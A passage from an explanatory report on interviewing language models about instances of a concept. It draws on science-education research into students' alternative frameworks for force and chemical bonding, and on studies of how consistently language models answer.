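# Interviewing Language Models to Find Coherent Alternative Concepts

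## Concepts, misconceptions and frameworks

A concept is a rule, category or principle that determines what counts as an instance across many situations. "Haiku" is a concept because anyone who knows the rule taught in English-speaking schools, three lines of five, seven and five syllables, can use it to classify poems they have never seen. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact rather than a concept because it can't be used to classify anything. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses both examples to make this distinction, and adds the example of a person who believes that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables. That person's haikus are all wrong in the same way, so a listener who works out the mistaken rule can predict the next mistake.

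Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may also follow their own rule for using a word. A model might systematically apply "force" to things that no physicist would call a force. One way to find out is the interview about instances, which science educators devised for schoolchildren. The interviewer shows situations one at a time and asks whether each is an instance of the concept, and why.

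Most of the vocabulary comes from the same educators. A meaning is canonical if it agrees with what the relevant experts accept. A single idea that departs from the canonical meaning is an alternative conception, or misconception. An alternative conceptual framework is a set of such ideas, connected by a shared principle, that a learner applies across a whole topic. However, Taber (2017), in *The Nature of Student Conceptions in Science*, lists about nine competing labels and finds little consistency in how researchers use them.

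Someone can use a different word without having a different concept. Taber once taught a student who called electron shells "electron shields" but otherwise understood them reasonably well. Instances are therefore of interest because they show how someone sorts things, whatever names they use.

### Four cases

Suppose four people look at five short poems and say of each whether it is a haiku.

| Poem | Canonical concept | Coherent alternative | Patchwork | Guessing (asked twice) |
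|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about a pond | yes | no | yes | yes, then no |
| 5-8-5, about a pond | no | yes | yes | no, then no |
| 5-7-5, about traffic | yes | no | yes | no, then yes |
| 5-8-5, about traffic | no | yes | no | yes, then yes |
| 4-6-4, about snow | no | no | yes | no, then yes |

The person with the coherent alternative counts syllables as carefully as the expert does, but to 5-8-5. The person with the patchwork has two local ideas and has never connected them: any three short lines about nature make a haiku, and a poem about anything else has to be 5-7-5. The guesser has no rule for what counts as a haiku.

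A teacher who only marked the answers would give three out of five to both the patchwork and, on the first round, the guesser. The 5-8-5 believer would come last with one, despite needing only a single correction. The teacher could tell the cases apart by looking at which answers were right rather than how many, provided the poems are ones that the candidate rules would classify differently.

The border between a coherent alternative and a patchwork is not sharp. "Three short lines about nature, or else 5-7-5" is also a rule, though a clumsy one, and with enough exceptions some rule will fit any list of answers. The test is whether a short rule, fixed beforehand, predicts the person's answers to poems they have not yet seen. Five yes-or-no answers can come out in 32 ways, so someone tossing a coin has a 3 per cent chance of matching the 5-8-5 rule on all five. If the interviewer looks at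 the answers first and then tries ten rules, each predicting a different pattern, the chance that one of them fits is 31 per cent.

In this report, a person or a model "holds" a concept if their use of the word follows a pattern that predicts their new answers. This definition leaves open whether models understand anything.

It also leaves open whether the idea existed before the question was asked. Taber describes a student who suggested in class that copper is magnetic. The student may have learned this somewhere, but Taber thinks it more likely that the student inferred it on the spot from two other ideas, that copper is a metal and that all metals are magnetic. Asking about aluminium would help. If the student says that aluminium is magnetic too, the student is applying a rule, even if they had never put it into words.

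Science educators disagree about how often learners have frameworks and how often they have only fragments. Taber thinks some ideas are isolated "islands of knowledge", while others form networks whose parts support one another. Mancoridis and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models. A model that misapplies a word may have a slightly misaligned but internally consistent version of the concept, or it may have conflicting notions of the same idea.

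### Stability, consistency and coherence

Three properties help to tell the cases apart, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- **Stability:** the same question, asked again, gets the same answer.
- **Consistency:** the person or model applies the concept alike when the wording, the order or the task changes.
- **Coherence:** the answers about different instances follow from one rule, whether or not the rule is correct.

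Someone who follows whichever textbook they opened last might define a haiku as 5-7-5 on Monday and 5-8-5 on Tuesday. Their answers are coherent each day but not stable, because the same poem gets two verdicts. Someone else judges other people's poems by 5-8-5 but writes 5-7-5 when asked for a haiku. Their answers follow one rule within each task but are inconsistent across the two. A third person has memorised a careless friend's verdicts on fifty poems and repeats them exactly, however the question is put. These answers are stable and consistent but follow no rule.

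Language models can be stable in overall accuracy without answering consistently when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, each question in several wordings. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so that any change had to come from the wording. Overall accuracy mostly moved by no more than five percentage points. But in the worst combination of model and question set, the usual verdict across the rewordings differed from the verdict on the original wording for 23 per cent of questions, and as many as 47 per cent of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. A few rewordings may have changed the meaning (human checkers agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of them asked the same thing), and the models were mostly small or old by late 2026. The questions also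 concerned facts and sums more than concepts. Even so, an interviewer who asks each question in only one wording would miss this kind of inconsistency.

If the randomness is left on, the stability of a model's answers can be measured. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with their own earlier use of a concept, then ran 200 of these tests five more times with identical prompts. On average, 92 per cent of the runs matched the most common result for that test. This is good, but slightly less impressive than it looks, because with two possible results and five runs, tossing a coin would score about 69 per cent on average.

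None of the three properties makes an answer correct, as the 5-8-5 believer shows. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) give another example in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. They asked a very small model for the largest planet in ten wordings, and its most common answer appeared only twice. After they compressed the model, it answered six of the ten with "the largest planet is the sun". This is a single anecdote, and they work for the company developing the compression method. Mancoridis and Hitzig have broader evidence. Among their models, the more self-consistent ones reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had validated. The correlation covers only ten models, and within any one model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes fell. Still, it is enough to rule out using consistency as a proxy for correctness.

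### How a language model answers

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most services make this choice partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely option.

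So the same model can answer "yes" and then "no" to the same question without having changed. Faghih and colleagues removed this randomness to isolate the effect of wording. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, kept each provider's default setting because most users cannot change it, and in their main experiment sent each prompt to each model ten times. Using the defaults gives a better idea of the answers users will get, but the defaults may differ between the models being compared.

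The prompt is the text that the model receives. In a chatbot, it usually includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service and is often hidden from the user. A system prompt that casts the model as a physics tutor may well lead it to give textbook definitions it would not otherwise give. Even a seemingly harmless request can affect the answers. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a reason along with each answer, most models' answers varied less between attempts, but answers differed more between models.

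A session is one conversation, started with no memory of earlier ones. Within a session, the model's previous answers are part of its input, so agreement between an early answer and a late one may be mostly copying. Agreement between separate sessions is better evidence of a coherent concept.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. It changes the model's parameters, so its effects carry over into every later session. An instruction in a prompt does not change the parameters and has an effect only while the prompt is present.

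### Where two concepts part

A chemistry teacher whom Taber worked with thought that any sample of a strong acid has a pH of 1. This was true of the acids his classes used in practical work, but diluting one of them a hundredfold would raise its pH to about 3. Tests using only the usual concentrations would not have distinguished the teacher's concept from the canonical one.

Something similar can happen with a neural network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly in systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional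 to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None made physical sense, and three left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The orbit network seems to be a patchwork that still predicts orbits accurately.

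However, a network that hasn't learned Newton's rule may have learned a different one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on a simpler version of the task and varied how many past positions each network could use. When a network could use only the last two positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost exactly. When it could use a hundred, they could read the force less accurately, but they could read the measurements of the planet's ellipse with near-perfect accuracy. That network was fitting a curve to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Someone who checked only for forces would have missed this and concluded that the network had learned Newton's rule imperfectly.

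The curve-fitting networks also predicted better over long stretches, so a test of prediction would have favoured them. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based networks would cope with situations quite unlike the training data. They did not test this, but one such situation might be a passing star knocking a planet off course. The old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path, but a calculation from its latest positions still could. None of this vindicates the original network, which Liu and colleagues also found inadequate. Although an orbit predictor can't be interviewed, the lesson for interviewers is to consider more than one rival rule before concluding that there is no rule.

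Readers often misunderstand what chatbots write. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions of probability from 0 to 100. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with about 37 in a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people, and most models also rated "unlikely" higher than people do. The models' numbers were still fairly consistent with each other. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. The models' averages add up to about 96, and people's to 85. In another test, the researchers gave a model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. For most models, the answer was reasonably close to the original number, though a few did no better than chance.

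That looks like a coherent alternative, but the average human answer of 37 may be misleading. People disagree about "possible", with some putting it near zero and others near fifty. The average therefore describes few actual speakers, and the models' 51 is close to the second group's answer. Physicists can say which meaning of "force" is canonical, but nobody has that authority over "possible", so a model can depart from the average without being wrong.

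People are also poor at noticing such differences among themselves. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The researchers estimated from the patterns of answers that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning in the population. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them. A patient who reads in a chatbot's reply that a side effect is "possible" will probably likewise take the word to mean what the patient would have meant by it.

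## Interviewing children about pictures of force

A physics teacher who hears a pupil say "force" can assume that the pupil means what the teacher would mean, which is the same mistake made by the patient who reads "possible". During a short sabbatical in England in 1979–80, Roger Osborne, a physics lecturer from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, worked out a way to check what people mean. He and John Gilbert, a science educator at the University of Surrey, showed people simple pictures and asked which ones had a force in them.

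The pictures took some trial and error. Bev France, a former student of Gilbert's, quotes his account in a lecture printed in SciCon's *Making Connections* (2012), the proceedings of a conference for New Zealand science teachers. The two men started with photographs, but people "just got the story from the background". Full drawings were also distracting, though less so. A female figure, for instance, brought ideas about gender into the answers. They ended up with stick figures, which also suited their limited drawing ability.

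Osborne and Gilbert (1980) describe the procedure in *A technique for exploring students' views of the world*. The interviewer talks with one student at a time about one word and tapes the conversation. The student looks at up to 20 cards, each showing a familiar situation. Normally only some of the situations are instances of the concept. For each card, the interviewer asks whether, "in your meaning of the word", an object such as a car or a ball has a force on it, and then asks "Why?" The student can ask about anything unclear in the picture before answering, and the interviewer can follow up on the student's reason, or on the answer if the student gives no reason.

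The open-ended "why?" has a longer history. In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget interviewed children about the sun, dreams and what is alive. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, Piaget (1929) objected to fixed tests because a question like "What makes the sun move?" suggests that something moves it. He also thought that merely watching children left too many of their ideas unspoken. His "clinical method", which he took from psychiatry, was to let the child talk, form a hypothesis about what the child believed, and test it by rewording the question or arguing against the answer. He discarded random answers and answers suggested by the question, and he was wary of stories that children made up for fun. But he kept answers that a child had worked out on the spot, as Taber's student may have done with the magnetic copper. When he dropped a stone into a glass of water, all the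 children under nine said that the water rose because the stone was heavy, though few of them had thought about it before.

Osborne and Gilbert probably drew on this method indirectly. Their article doesn't cite Piaget, but it cites several science educators who were already using in-depth interviews. Gilbert remembered that Osborne was unhappy with "deterministic interpretations" of Piaget, presumably those in which a child's stage of development determines what the child can understand. The cards made the interview more uniform than Piaget's because every student could respond to the same situations.

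### Four cards and forty students

For their study of force, Osborne and Gilbert interviewed 40 people of average scholastic ability, aged 7 to 19. The 19-year-olds had all studied some science at secondary school, and some had completed A-level physics, the advanced course that English pupils take before university. The article prints four of the cards, which show a man pushing a car that will not move, a cyclist who is neither pedalling nor braking, a golf ball in flight, and a man standing on the moon.

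| Card | Forces according to physics | A student who said yes | A student who said no or doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | the push, friction, gravity, the ground's support | "he is forcing the car" (9, 11, 13) | "he cannot get it to move" (11, 13) |
| Bike | gravity, friction, air resistance, the ground's support | "it is forcing itself to stop" (9) | "he is not pedalling or anything" (9, 11, 13) |
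| Golf ball | gravity, air resistance | "the force from when he hit it is still on it" (9 to 19) | "perhaps the ball could be trying to stop" (9) |
| Man on the moon | the moon's gravity, the ground's support | "there is some gravity on the moon" (19) | "there is no gravity" (11, 13) |

The numbers in brackets are the ages of students who gave that answer or a similar one.

A physicist would say yes to all four cards, so a student who said yes to everything would get full marks. It's hard to draw something with no force on it, because gravity pulls on everything in an ordinary scene. The students' reasons are therefore more informative than their yes-or-no answers. Some of the younger students connected force with people, as in everyday talk of forcing something. One nine-year-old said there was no force on the car because a car can't feel anything, but thought there was one on the man because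 he had to push. Others attributed intentions to objects, or recognised a force only where they could see its effect.

Students of almost every age made the same mistake about the golf ball. They were right that there was a force on it, but they meant a force from the club that had stayed with the ball. A 19-year-old who had completed A-level physics said something similar about the bike: the force had passed from the cyclist and was "now still adherent in the bike". In physics, a moving object needs no force to keep it going. Once the ball leaves the club, the golfer's push ends and only gravity and air resistance act on the ball.

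These students may have had a reasonable concept under the wrong name. Physicists use the word "momentum" for something that a push gives to an object, that the object carries along, and that friction takes away. Someone who used "force" in this sense would say yes to the bike and the golf ball, but no to the stationary car and the man on the moon. Interviewers could test this short rule with the cards. But Osborne and Gilbert grouped their quotations by type of answer rather than by student, so readers can't see whether the people who found a force in the golf ball also denied that there was one on the car. They say that children's ideas form coherent structures, but their quotations show only that particular ideas exist.

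The paper comes closest to following individual students when it discusses air and gravity. Some students, including 19-year-olds, looked at a card of a man in a satellite and said that there was no air up there and therefore no gravity. Later in the interview, they said that there was some gravity on the moon but, when asked, that there was no air. Others were more consistent and concluded, wrongly, that the moon had no gravity either. The first group got the moon card right by abandoning their rule, perhaps because they had heard that the moon has gravity and had never connected this with their idea about air. A teacher who saw only their answers to that card would not have noticed the mistaken idea.

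### Why not ask for a definition?

Osborne and Gilbert thought that classifying instances was "more pertinent and penetrating than asking for a definition". Many of the older students could recite definitions and use scientific words that seemed appropriate, but their answers about the cards quickly showed how little some of them understood. For example, a 19-year-old with A-level physics knew that friction was affecting the coasting bike, but said there was no force because friction "is not a force in my meaning of the word".

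The bike slows down mainly because of friction and air resistance. A student can repeat that a force is whatever changes an object's motion without deciding whether friction is a force, but has to decide when asked about the card. The student may also misunderstand the words in the definition.

However, the example is weaker than it looks, because the student was giving their own meaning of the word, as the interviewer had asked. The same student might well have said that physicists call friction a force. Gilbert, Osborne and Fensham's *Children's Science and Its Consequences for Teaching* (1982) describes pupils who learn the scientific view for examinations but don't adopt it elsewhere. One 14-year-old explained where the water from a dry saucer had gone by repeating what "the teachers tell me" about clouds. When asked where they personally thought it had gone, the pupil said "I don't know".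 For such pupils, whether something is a force "in your meaning of the word" is a different question from whether it is one "in physics", so an interviewer who wants to know both has to ask both.

### Kettles and jars

The saucer comes from a companion method, the interview about events, which uses real demonstrations instead of drawings. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate it with interviews of 43 New Zealand pupils, aged 10 to 17, about physical change. Each pupil dried the outside of a closed jar of ice and set it aside, watched a kettle boil, held a saucer in the steam, and stirred sugar into a cup of the hot water. By then the saucer had dried and the jar was wet again. The interviewer asked what had happened to each, then took the lid off the jar and asked about the ice and water inside.

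One 15-year-old explained well how water vapour in the air condenses on a cold jar. But a younger pupil thought the water had come through the glass, and so did another 15-year-old, who said it was "like diffusion through air". This older pupil had learned a scientific word in lessons and applied it to the old idea. A 13-year-old remembered the word "particle" from the science lab. When asked which things in the jar of iced water were the particles, the pupil said, "The ice blocks." A teacher who heard this pupil recite that water is made of particles would not have suspected the misunderstanding.

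With the cards, the interviewer supplies a word and finds out where the student thinks it applies, whereas with the kettle and jar, the interviewer mostly asks what is happening and the student chooses the words. Gilbert and colleagues used the cards mainly to study the meanings of words and the events to study views of the world, but a question about one easily becomes a question about the other, as the examples of "diffusion" and "particle" show.

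### What can go wrong

One difficulty Osborne and Gilbert acknowledged was choosing a set of instances small enough for an interview but large enough to reveal the concept. Without the satellite card, for example, the interviewer would probably have missed the contradiction about gravity.

They also warned that the order of the cards might influence the answers. Piaget had noticed that if an interviewer asks whether a fish, a bird, the sun, the moon, the clouds and the wind are alive, the series encourages the child to keep saying yes. Shuffling the cards for each student would at least stop the order from biasing everyone's answers in the same direction.

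The technique also took a lot of time. In two years, researchers had used it in more than 200 half-hour interviews, on work, energy, electric current and light as well as force. That left over a hundred hours of tape to transcribe and analyse. Osborne and Gilbert thought the insights justified the time, and others evidently agreed. Watts (1983), in *A study of alternative frameworks in school science*, used a similar interview for force, energy, heat and light, and analysed about 134 conversations.

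Transcripts are also difficult to analyse and to report briefly. The 1980 article does not report how common each idea was. According to Ioannides and Vosniadou in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, a later book by Osborne and Peter Freyberg reported that more than half of the students, aged 7 to 19, thought the golf ball contained a force acting in the direction of its motion. That may no longer be typical, at least among older students. For *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) gave questions from older studies to students at six American universities who had been taught about forces. In the original study of a swinging pendulum, 63 per cent of students had drawn a force that seemed to come from the motion itself. Only 14.5 per cent of the new students drew any horizontal force, though the figure for individual courses ranged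 from 4.5 to 36.8 per cent. The researchers could not say why the results were so different, but better teaching is one possibility.

Whether each person applies an idea consistently matters more here than how common the idea is. Two teams have used picture interviews to study this consistency, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Ioannides and Vosniadou showed 27 drawings to 105 Greek children aged 4 to 15 and asked about the forces on the objects. They concluded that 88.6 per cent of the children used one of a small number of internally consistent meanings of force. The youngest tended to think of force as a property of big or heavy things, and many older children thought of it as something objects acquire when set in motion, much like the force in the golf ball.

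diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, then asked 30 American children and teenagers a shorter set of very similar questions. Only five fully matched any of the Greek meanings, and all five fell into a loose category for people who mention gravity along with other forces. Even when the researchers excluded preschoolers and allowed two mismatches in ten sets of questions, only 10 of the remaining 21 matched a meaning, nine of them in that same category. The answers weren't random, but no short list of rules described them well.

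The American researchers already favoured the view that learners have fragments rather than frameworks, but they had expected this part of their study to reproduce the Greek result. Ioannides and Vosniadou had adjusted their list of meanings after looking at the children's answers, which makes a good fit easier to get. They also allowed some leeway in matching. For example, a child who thought that force came from weight could say that a light object had none. diSessa and colleagues kept this leeway but fixed the meanings in advance, which made their test harder. Their study was also small and in another language, and they alternated the word "force" with "push or pull", although they found little sign that the change of wording mattered.

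They could check this because they had asked about a large rock on the ground three times, twice in the same words. Of the 21 school-age participants, four changed their answer when the same question was repeated, and only two did when it was reworded. An interviewer who had asked only once would have taken those four students' answers as their concepts.

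## The octet framework of chemistry students

An interviewer who repeats a question within one interview, as diSessa and colleagues did with the rock, can catch answers that change within the hour. Keith Taber questioned the same people for up to two years. Between January 1991 and May 1994, he interviewed 15 students taking the two-year A-level chemistry course at an English further education college. He showed them simple drawings of atoms, molecules and similar things, much as Osborne and Gilbert had used their cards, and asked whether things were stable and why bonds formed. In *An alternative conceptual framework from chemistry education*, Taber (1998) argues that many of the students' mistakes followed from one idea, that atoms react to fill their outer shells.

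### Shells, ions and bonds

An atom has a positively charged nucleus surrounded by negatively charged electrons. In the simple model that schools teach, the electrons sit in shells. A sodium atom has 11 electrons, with two in the first shell, eight in the second and one in the third, which chemists write as 2.8.1. Chlorine has 17 electrons, arranged 2.8.7. An atom that has lost or gained electrons has an electric charge and is called an ion. In compounds such as common salt, sodium has lost its outer electron (Na⁺, arranged 2.8) and chlorine has gained one (Cl⁻, arranged 2.8.8).

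Neon and argon, which hardly react with anything, have eight outer electrons. Chemists therefore use the octet rule, a rule of thumb that in most stable, simple molecules and ions, each atom has eight outer electrons, or two if it is hydrogen or helium. The rule helps beginners predict formulas. For example, nitrogen has five outer electrons, and sharing one with each of three hydrogen atoms brings the count to eight, so ammonia is NH₃ rather than NH₂.

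However, the rule doesn't explain why reactions happen. Hydrogen gas (H₂) reacts with fluorine gas (F₂) to form hydrogen fluoride, even though the atoms in both gases already share electrons and satisfy the rule as well as they do in the product. Chemists explain such reactions by the forces between charges. Nuclei attract electrons, like charges repel, and the atoms end up in an arrangement with lower energy.

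The same forces explain bonds. In a covalent bond, two nuclei both attract the electrons between them. In an ionic bond, ions with opposite charges attract each other. Common salt is a regular lattice in which each sodium ion attracts its six nearest chloride ions equally, so salt contains no molecules.

### What follows from full shells

All 15 students used full shells to explain bonding at some point. One told Taber that electrons move between atoms because the atoms "want a full outer shell". Taber asked why they want one, and the student said that it makes them stable. Taber then asked why it makes them stable, and the student said because the outer shells are full.

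Many of the students took atoms "wanting" electrons to be the explanation itself. Chemists also talk this way, but as shorthand for an explanation in terms of forces.

The idea has consequences, which are clearest for salt. Taber (2013), in *A common core to chemical conceptions*, sets out how one step leads to the next:

1. Sodium gives an electron to chlorine so that both have full shells, and this transfer is the ionic bond.
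2. An ion therefore has a bond only with the ion it exchanged an electron with.
3. Sodium has only one outer electron to give, so it can form only one bond.
4. Each sodium ion is therefore paired with one chloride ion, and the pair is a molecule of salt.
5. Since salt crystals hold together, there must also be weaker attractions between the pairs, which are "just forces" and not proper bonds.

When Taber showed students a drawing of a layer of salt, some confidently pointed out which neighbouring ions had exchanged electrons and were therefore bonded. One argued that sodium could not form six ionic bonds unless it became Na⁶⁺. No chemist would say this, but it follows if you count bonds by counting transferred electrons.

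Students also applied the principle to other substances. A metal has no obvious way of giving all its atoms full shells, so some students denied that metals have proper bonds. Another student suggested that the electrons move around, so that each atom has a full shell for some of the time. Water molecules attract each other through hydrogen bonds, but several students dismissed these as only attractions, not bonds, because the atoms' shells are already full.

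Many students also spoke as if electrons belonged to particular atoms and would return to them when a bond broke. This fits well with the idea that a bond depends on which atom gave an electron to which, but it does not follow from the idea of full shells alone.

The hydrogen and fluorine reaction is a good test because full shells cannot explain it. Taber later wrote a question for schools that gave the formulas H₂ and F₂, and students still commonly answered that the atoms needed to fill their shells, imagining separate atoms even though the question showed molecules. German researchers had a similar result with hydrogen and chlorine. In *Comment on "What resources do high school students activate"* (2023), Taber notes that 11 of the Germans' 16 student groups gave full shells as the driving force.

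### An ion with seven extra electrons

A striking consequence concerns Na⁷⁻, an ion that no student had met. The ions that students meet at this level rarely have a charge greater than three. A sodium atom would form Na⁷⁻ by gaining seven electrons, which would give it the arrangement 2.8.8, with eight outer electrons like argon. But it would have 18 electrons around a nucleus with only 11 positive charges, so the electrons' mutual repulsion would make it extremely unstable.

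Taber found the students' view of this ion unexpectedly. *College students' conceptions of chemical stability* (Taber, 2009) describes two surveys, of 110 and 330 students. In each, 83 per cent agreed that a sodium atom would become stable if it either lost one electron or gained seven. To make sure they had not misread the statement, Taber drew Na⁺, Na and Na⁷⁻ and asked students to compare their stability in pairs. Over several rounds, 59 of 81 students judged Na⁷⁻ more stable than the neutral atom.

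Most students also judged Na⁺ more stable than the atom, but this is weaker evidence about their concept because the answer has a reasonable defence that does not apply to Na⁷⁻. The atom is more stable in isolation, since a lone sodium ion will attract an electron and a lone atom will not eject one. But the Royal Society of Chemistry, which published the questions for teachers, accepts that students may reasonably be thinking of real substances, where Na⁺ is common.

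The students might also have been using "stable" only as a label for anything with eight outer electrons, so Taber asked another 28 students what would happen to a sodium atom and a sodium ion. Of these, 24 called the ion more stable, and 18 said that the atom would emit an electron to become one. Most of them therefore drew a false prediction from "stable" rather than using it only as a label.

He then tested the rule on other elements with 152 students at five institutions. The table shows how many preferred each strange ion or atom to the ordinary atom.

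| Compared with the ordinary atom | Outer electrons | Judged it more stable |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium with seven extra electrons | 8 | 21 of 33 |
| Beryllium with six extra electrons | 8 | 13 of 27 |
| Carbon with four extra electrons | 8 | 17 of 30 |
| Carbon with four electrons missing | 2 | 17 of 30 |
| Chlorine with 11 extra electrons | 18 | 12 of 31 |
| Chlorine with an electron moved from the innermost shell to the outer one | 8 | 17 of 31 |

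About half of the students followed the rule, which is a lot for such implausible ions. Their reasons are better evidence of the octet framework, since 82 of the 97 judgements in the last column came with an explanation about full shells or eight outer electrons.

The students' answers about the chlorine ion with 11 extra electrons also show that by "full" they mostly meant having eight outer electrons. The third shell can hold 18, although students usually say that eight fill it. Someone who took "full" literally would prefer this ion, which has 18 outer electrons, to ordinary Cl⁻, which has eight. Only two of the 31 students did, while 19 preferred Cl⁻, and some objected that the other ion had too many electrons.

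The students came from classes whose teachers had volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for students in general. The drawings showed electrons in shells, which may have encouraged students to think about shells. One short rule predicts many students' answers about different elements, but each of the 152 students answered only one version of the questions, so the results don't show that any one student would have applied the rule to all of those elements.

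### Two meanings of "framework"

The same difference between a group and its members underlies a dispute about whether alternative frameworks exist. Taber distinguishes two uses of the word "framework". The science educator Rosalind Driver used it for a structure in one person's head that helps that person make sense of the world. Gilbert and Watts used it for a description that a researcher puts together from what many people say, and they called such descriptions "mild caricatures".

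Watts had summed up schoolchildren's ideas about force in eight frameworks of this composite kind, each assembled from the ideas of many pupils. In 1994, by Taber's account, J. Kuiper looked for these frameworks in individual students of his own, could not confirm them, and concluded that students in general have no alternative framework for force. Taber replied that Watts had never claimed that they did, since Watts had written that each description came "from no one pupil".

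The reply defends Watts, but it also limits what a composite can show. Suppose one student believes only that an ionic bond is a transfer of electrons, a second only that salt contains molecules, and a third only that some attractions are "just forces". A researcher who pooled their transcripts could link these beliefs into a neat chain, although none of the students had done so.

Taber presents the octet framework as a composite and doubts that many students' ideas would match all of it. *A common core to chemical conceptions* adds that researchers in several countries have found parts of the framework, but that nobody has set out to replicate the whole. In a questionnaire about ionic bonds, many students in Britain accepted a mixture of taught and alternative ideas.

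He has some evidence of connections within individuals. The student who mentioned Na⁶⁺ was using the number of electrons lost to work out the number of bonds. But the 1998 article mostly illustrates each idea with separate quotations and, like Osborne and Gilbert's, rarely makes clear which ones came from the same student. There is good evidence that students widely share a core principle, but weaker evidence that any one student holds the complete framework. A researcher who pools answers from several language models could likewise assemble a framework that none of them has.

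### Theories or pieces?

Researchers also disagree about how coherent an individual's ideas are. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer think that children build a small number of coherent models. Andrea diSessa thinks that people's untaught understanding of physics is "knowledge in pieces", made up of hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, and that different situations bring different ones to mind.

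Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, studied how children reconcile the ground looking flat with adults telling them the earth is round. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, they put 48 questions to each of 60 children aged 6 to 11. Some children seemed to think of the earth as a flattened ball, and others as a hollow one with people living inside. A later paper, *Children's knowledge of the earth*, reports that 80 to 85 per cent of children in this study and a follow-up had a definite model, correct or not.

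Other researchers got a very different result with different questions. In *Is the world round or flat?*, 59 children aged 6 to 8 answered multiple-choice questions and picked from a set of three-dimensional models. Only 10 per cent showed any sign of a coherent wrong model, and the other wrong answers were unsystematic. This method can mislead, because a child may recognise a globe among the options without being able to explain how people live on it. But the original test seems to have been misleading too. In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) gave that test to expert astronomers, many of whom answered in ways that would have counted as evidence of a naive model in a young child.

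On the other side, diSessa and colleagues extended their version of the Greek study of force with questions about a ball whirling in a circle on a string and a ball running in a circle inside a tube. To a physicist, these are the same, because the string and the wall of the tube both force the ball inwards. The researchers expected people to treat them differently, since a string seems to pull while a tube seems only to guide. Of the 18 school-age participants who answered, 12 said the forces were different. Eight of the 18 had earlier seemed to share one meaning of force, and they split five to three on this question.

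The researchers also checked whether they had overlooked the right meanings. They compared every participant's answers with every other participant's, again allowing two mismatches. If each of the 30 participants had used one of the same seven meanings, at least 50 pairs should have matched, but only 11 did. Random answers would have produced almost no matches. So the participants had something in common, but not a short list of shared rules. Some of them could still have had coherent rules of their own.

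Part of the disagreement may come from differences among the people studied. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (2013) notes that the consistency of students' explanations of force varies substantially between studies in different countries, and even between schools in the United States. Taber thinks that learners have both frameworks and isolated ideas.

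The octet framework may have grown from a small intuition of the kind diSessa describes. Taber suspects that students find full shells appealing because they sense that complete or symmetrical things are special. Lessons then let them apply this intuition. Schools teach the octet rule years before they explain why reactions happen, and some textbooks say outright that atoms strive for full shells. Nobody has everyday experience of electron shells, so students must get the materials for this concept from teachers and books. In this way, they resemble language models more than the children who thought about golf balls do.

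### Tajinder's three explanations

To find out whether one person has a framework, a researcher has to study one person. Taber (2000), in *Multiple frameworks?*, describes a student called Tajinder, whom he interviewed 23 times during the two-year course. Tajinder turned out to have three ways of explaining a chemical bond:

- Atoms bond to get full outer shells.
- Atoms bond because this lowers their energy.
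- Atoms bond because opposite charges attract.

At first, he explained bonds only by full shells. He already knew that a nucleus attracts electrons but didn't connect this with bonding. In his second term, he began to explain metals by the forces between their particles, and by the third he was also talking about energy. He kept the old explanation alongside the new ones. By the end of the course he was using it less, but it was still prominent.

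In an interview in his second year, Tajinder used all three explanations for the oxygen molecule. He began by saying that each atom has six outer electrons and wants eight, so the two share. Later he said that bonding takes the atoms to a lower energy, and then that the positive core of each atom can attract electrons from the other. When Taber summarised these explanations, Tajinder agreed that there were three and said, "I don't think any single one is totally correct". Which one he used depended on the situation. About four weeks later, he used all three again for the hydrogen molecule.

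A sceptic could say that Tajinder was just producing whatever phrases came to mind. Taber applied three tests to rule this out.

He checked whether Tajinder kept using each principle over a long time. Tajinder explained covalent bonds in terms of full shells in his first interview and was still doing so 17 months later. If Tajinder had made the idea up to satisfy the interviewer, it probably would not have lasted.

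He also checked whether Tajinder used each principle in different contexts. Tajinder used full shells to explain water, carbon dioxide, salt and iron, as well as why neon doesn't react. If he had only memorised a sentence about salt, he would not have been able to explain neon.

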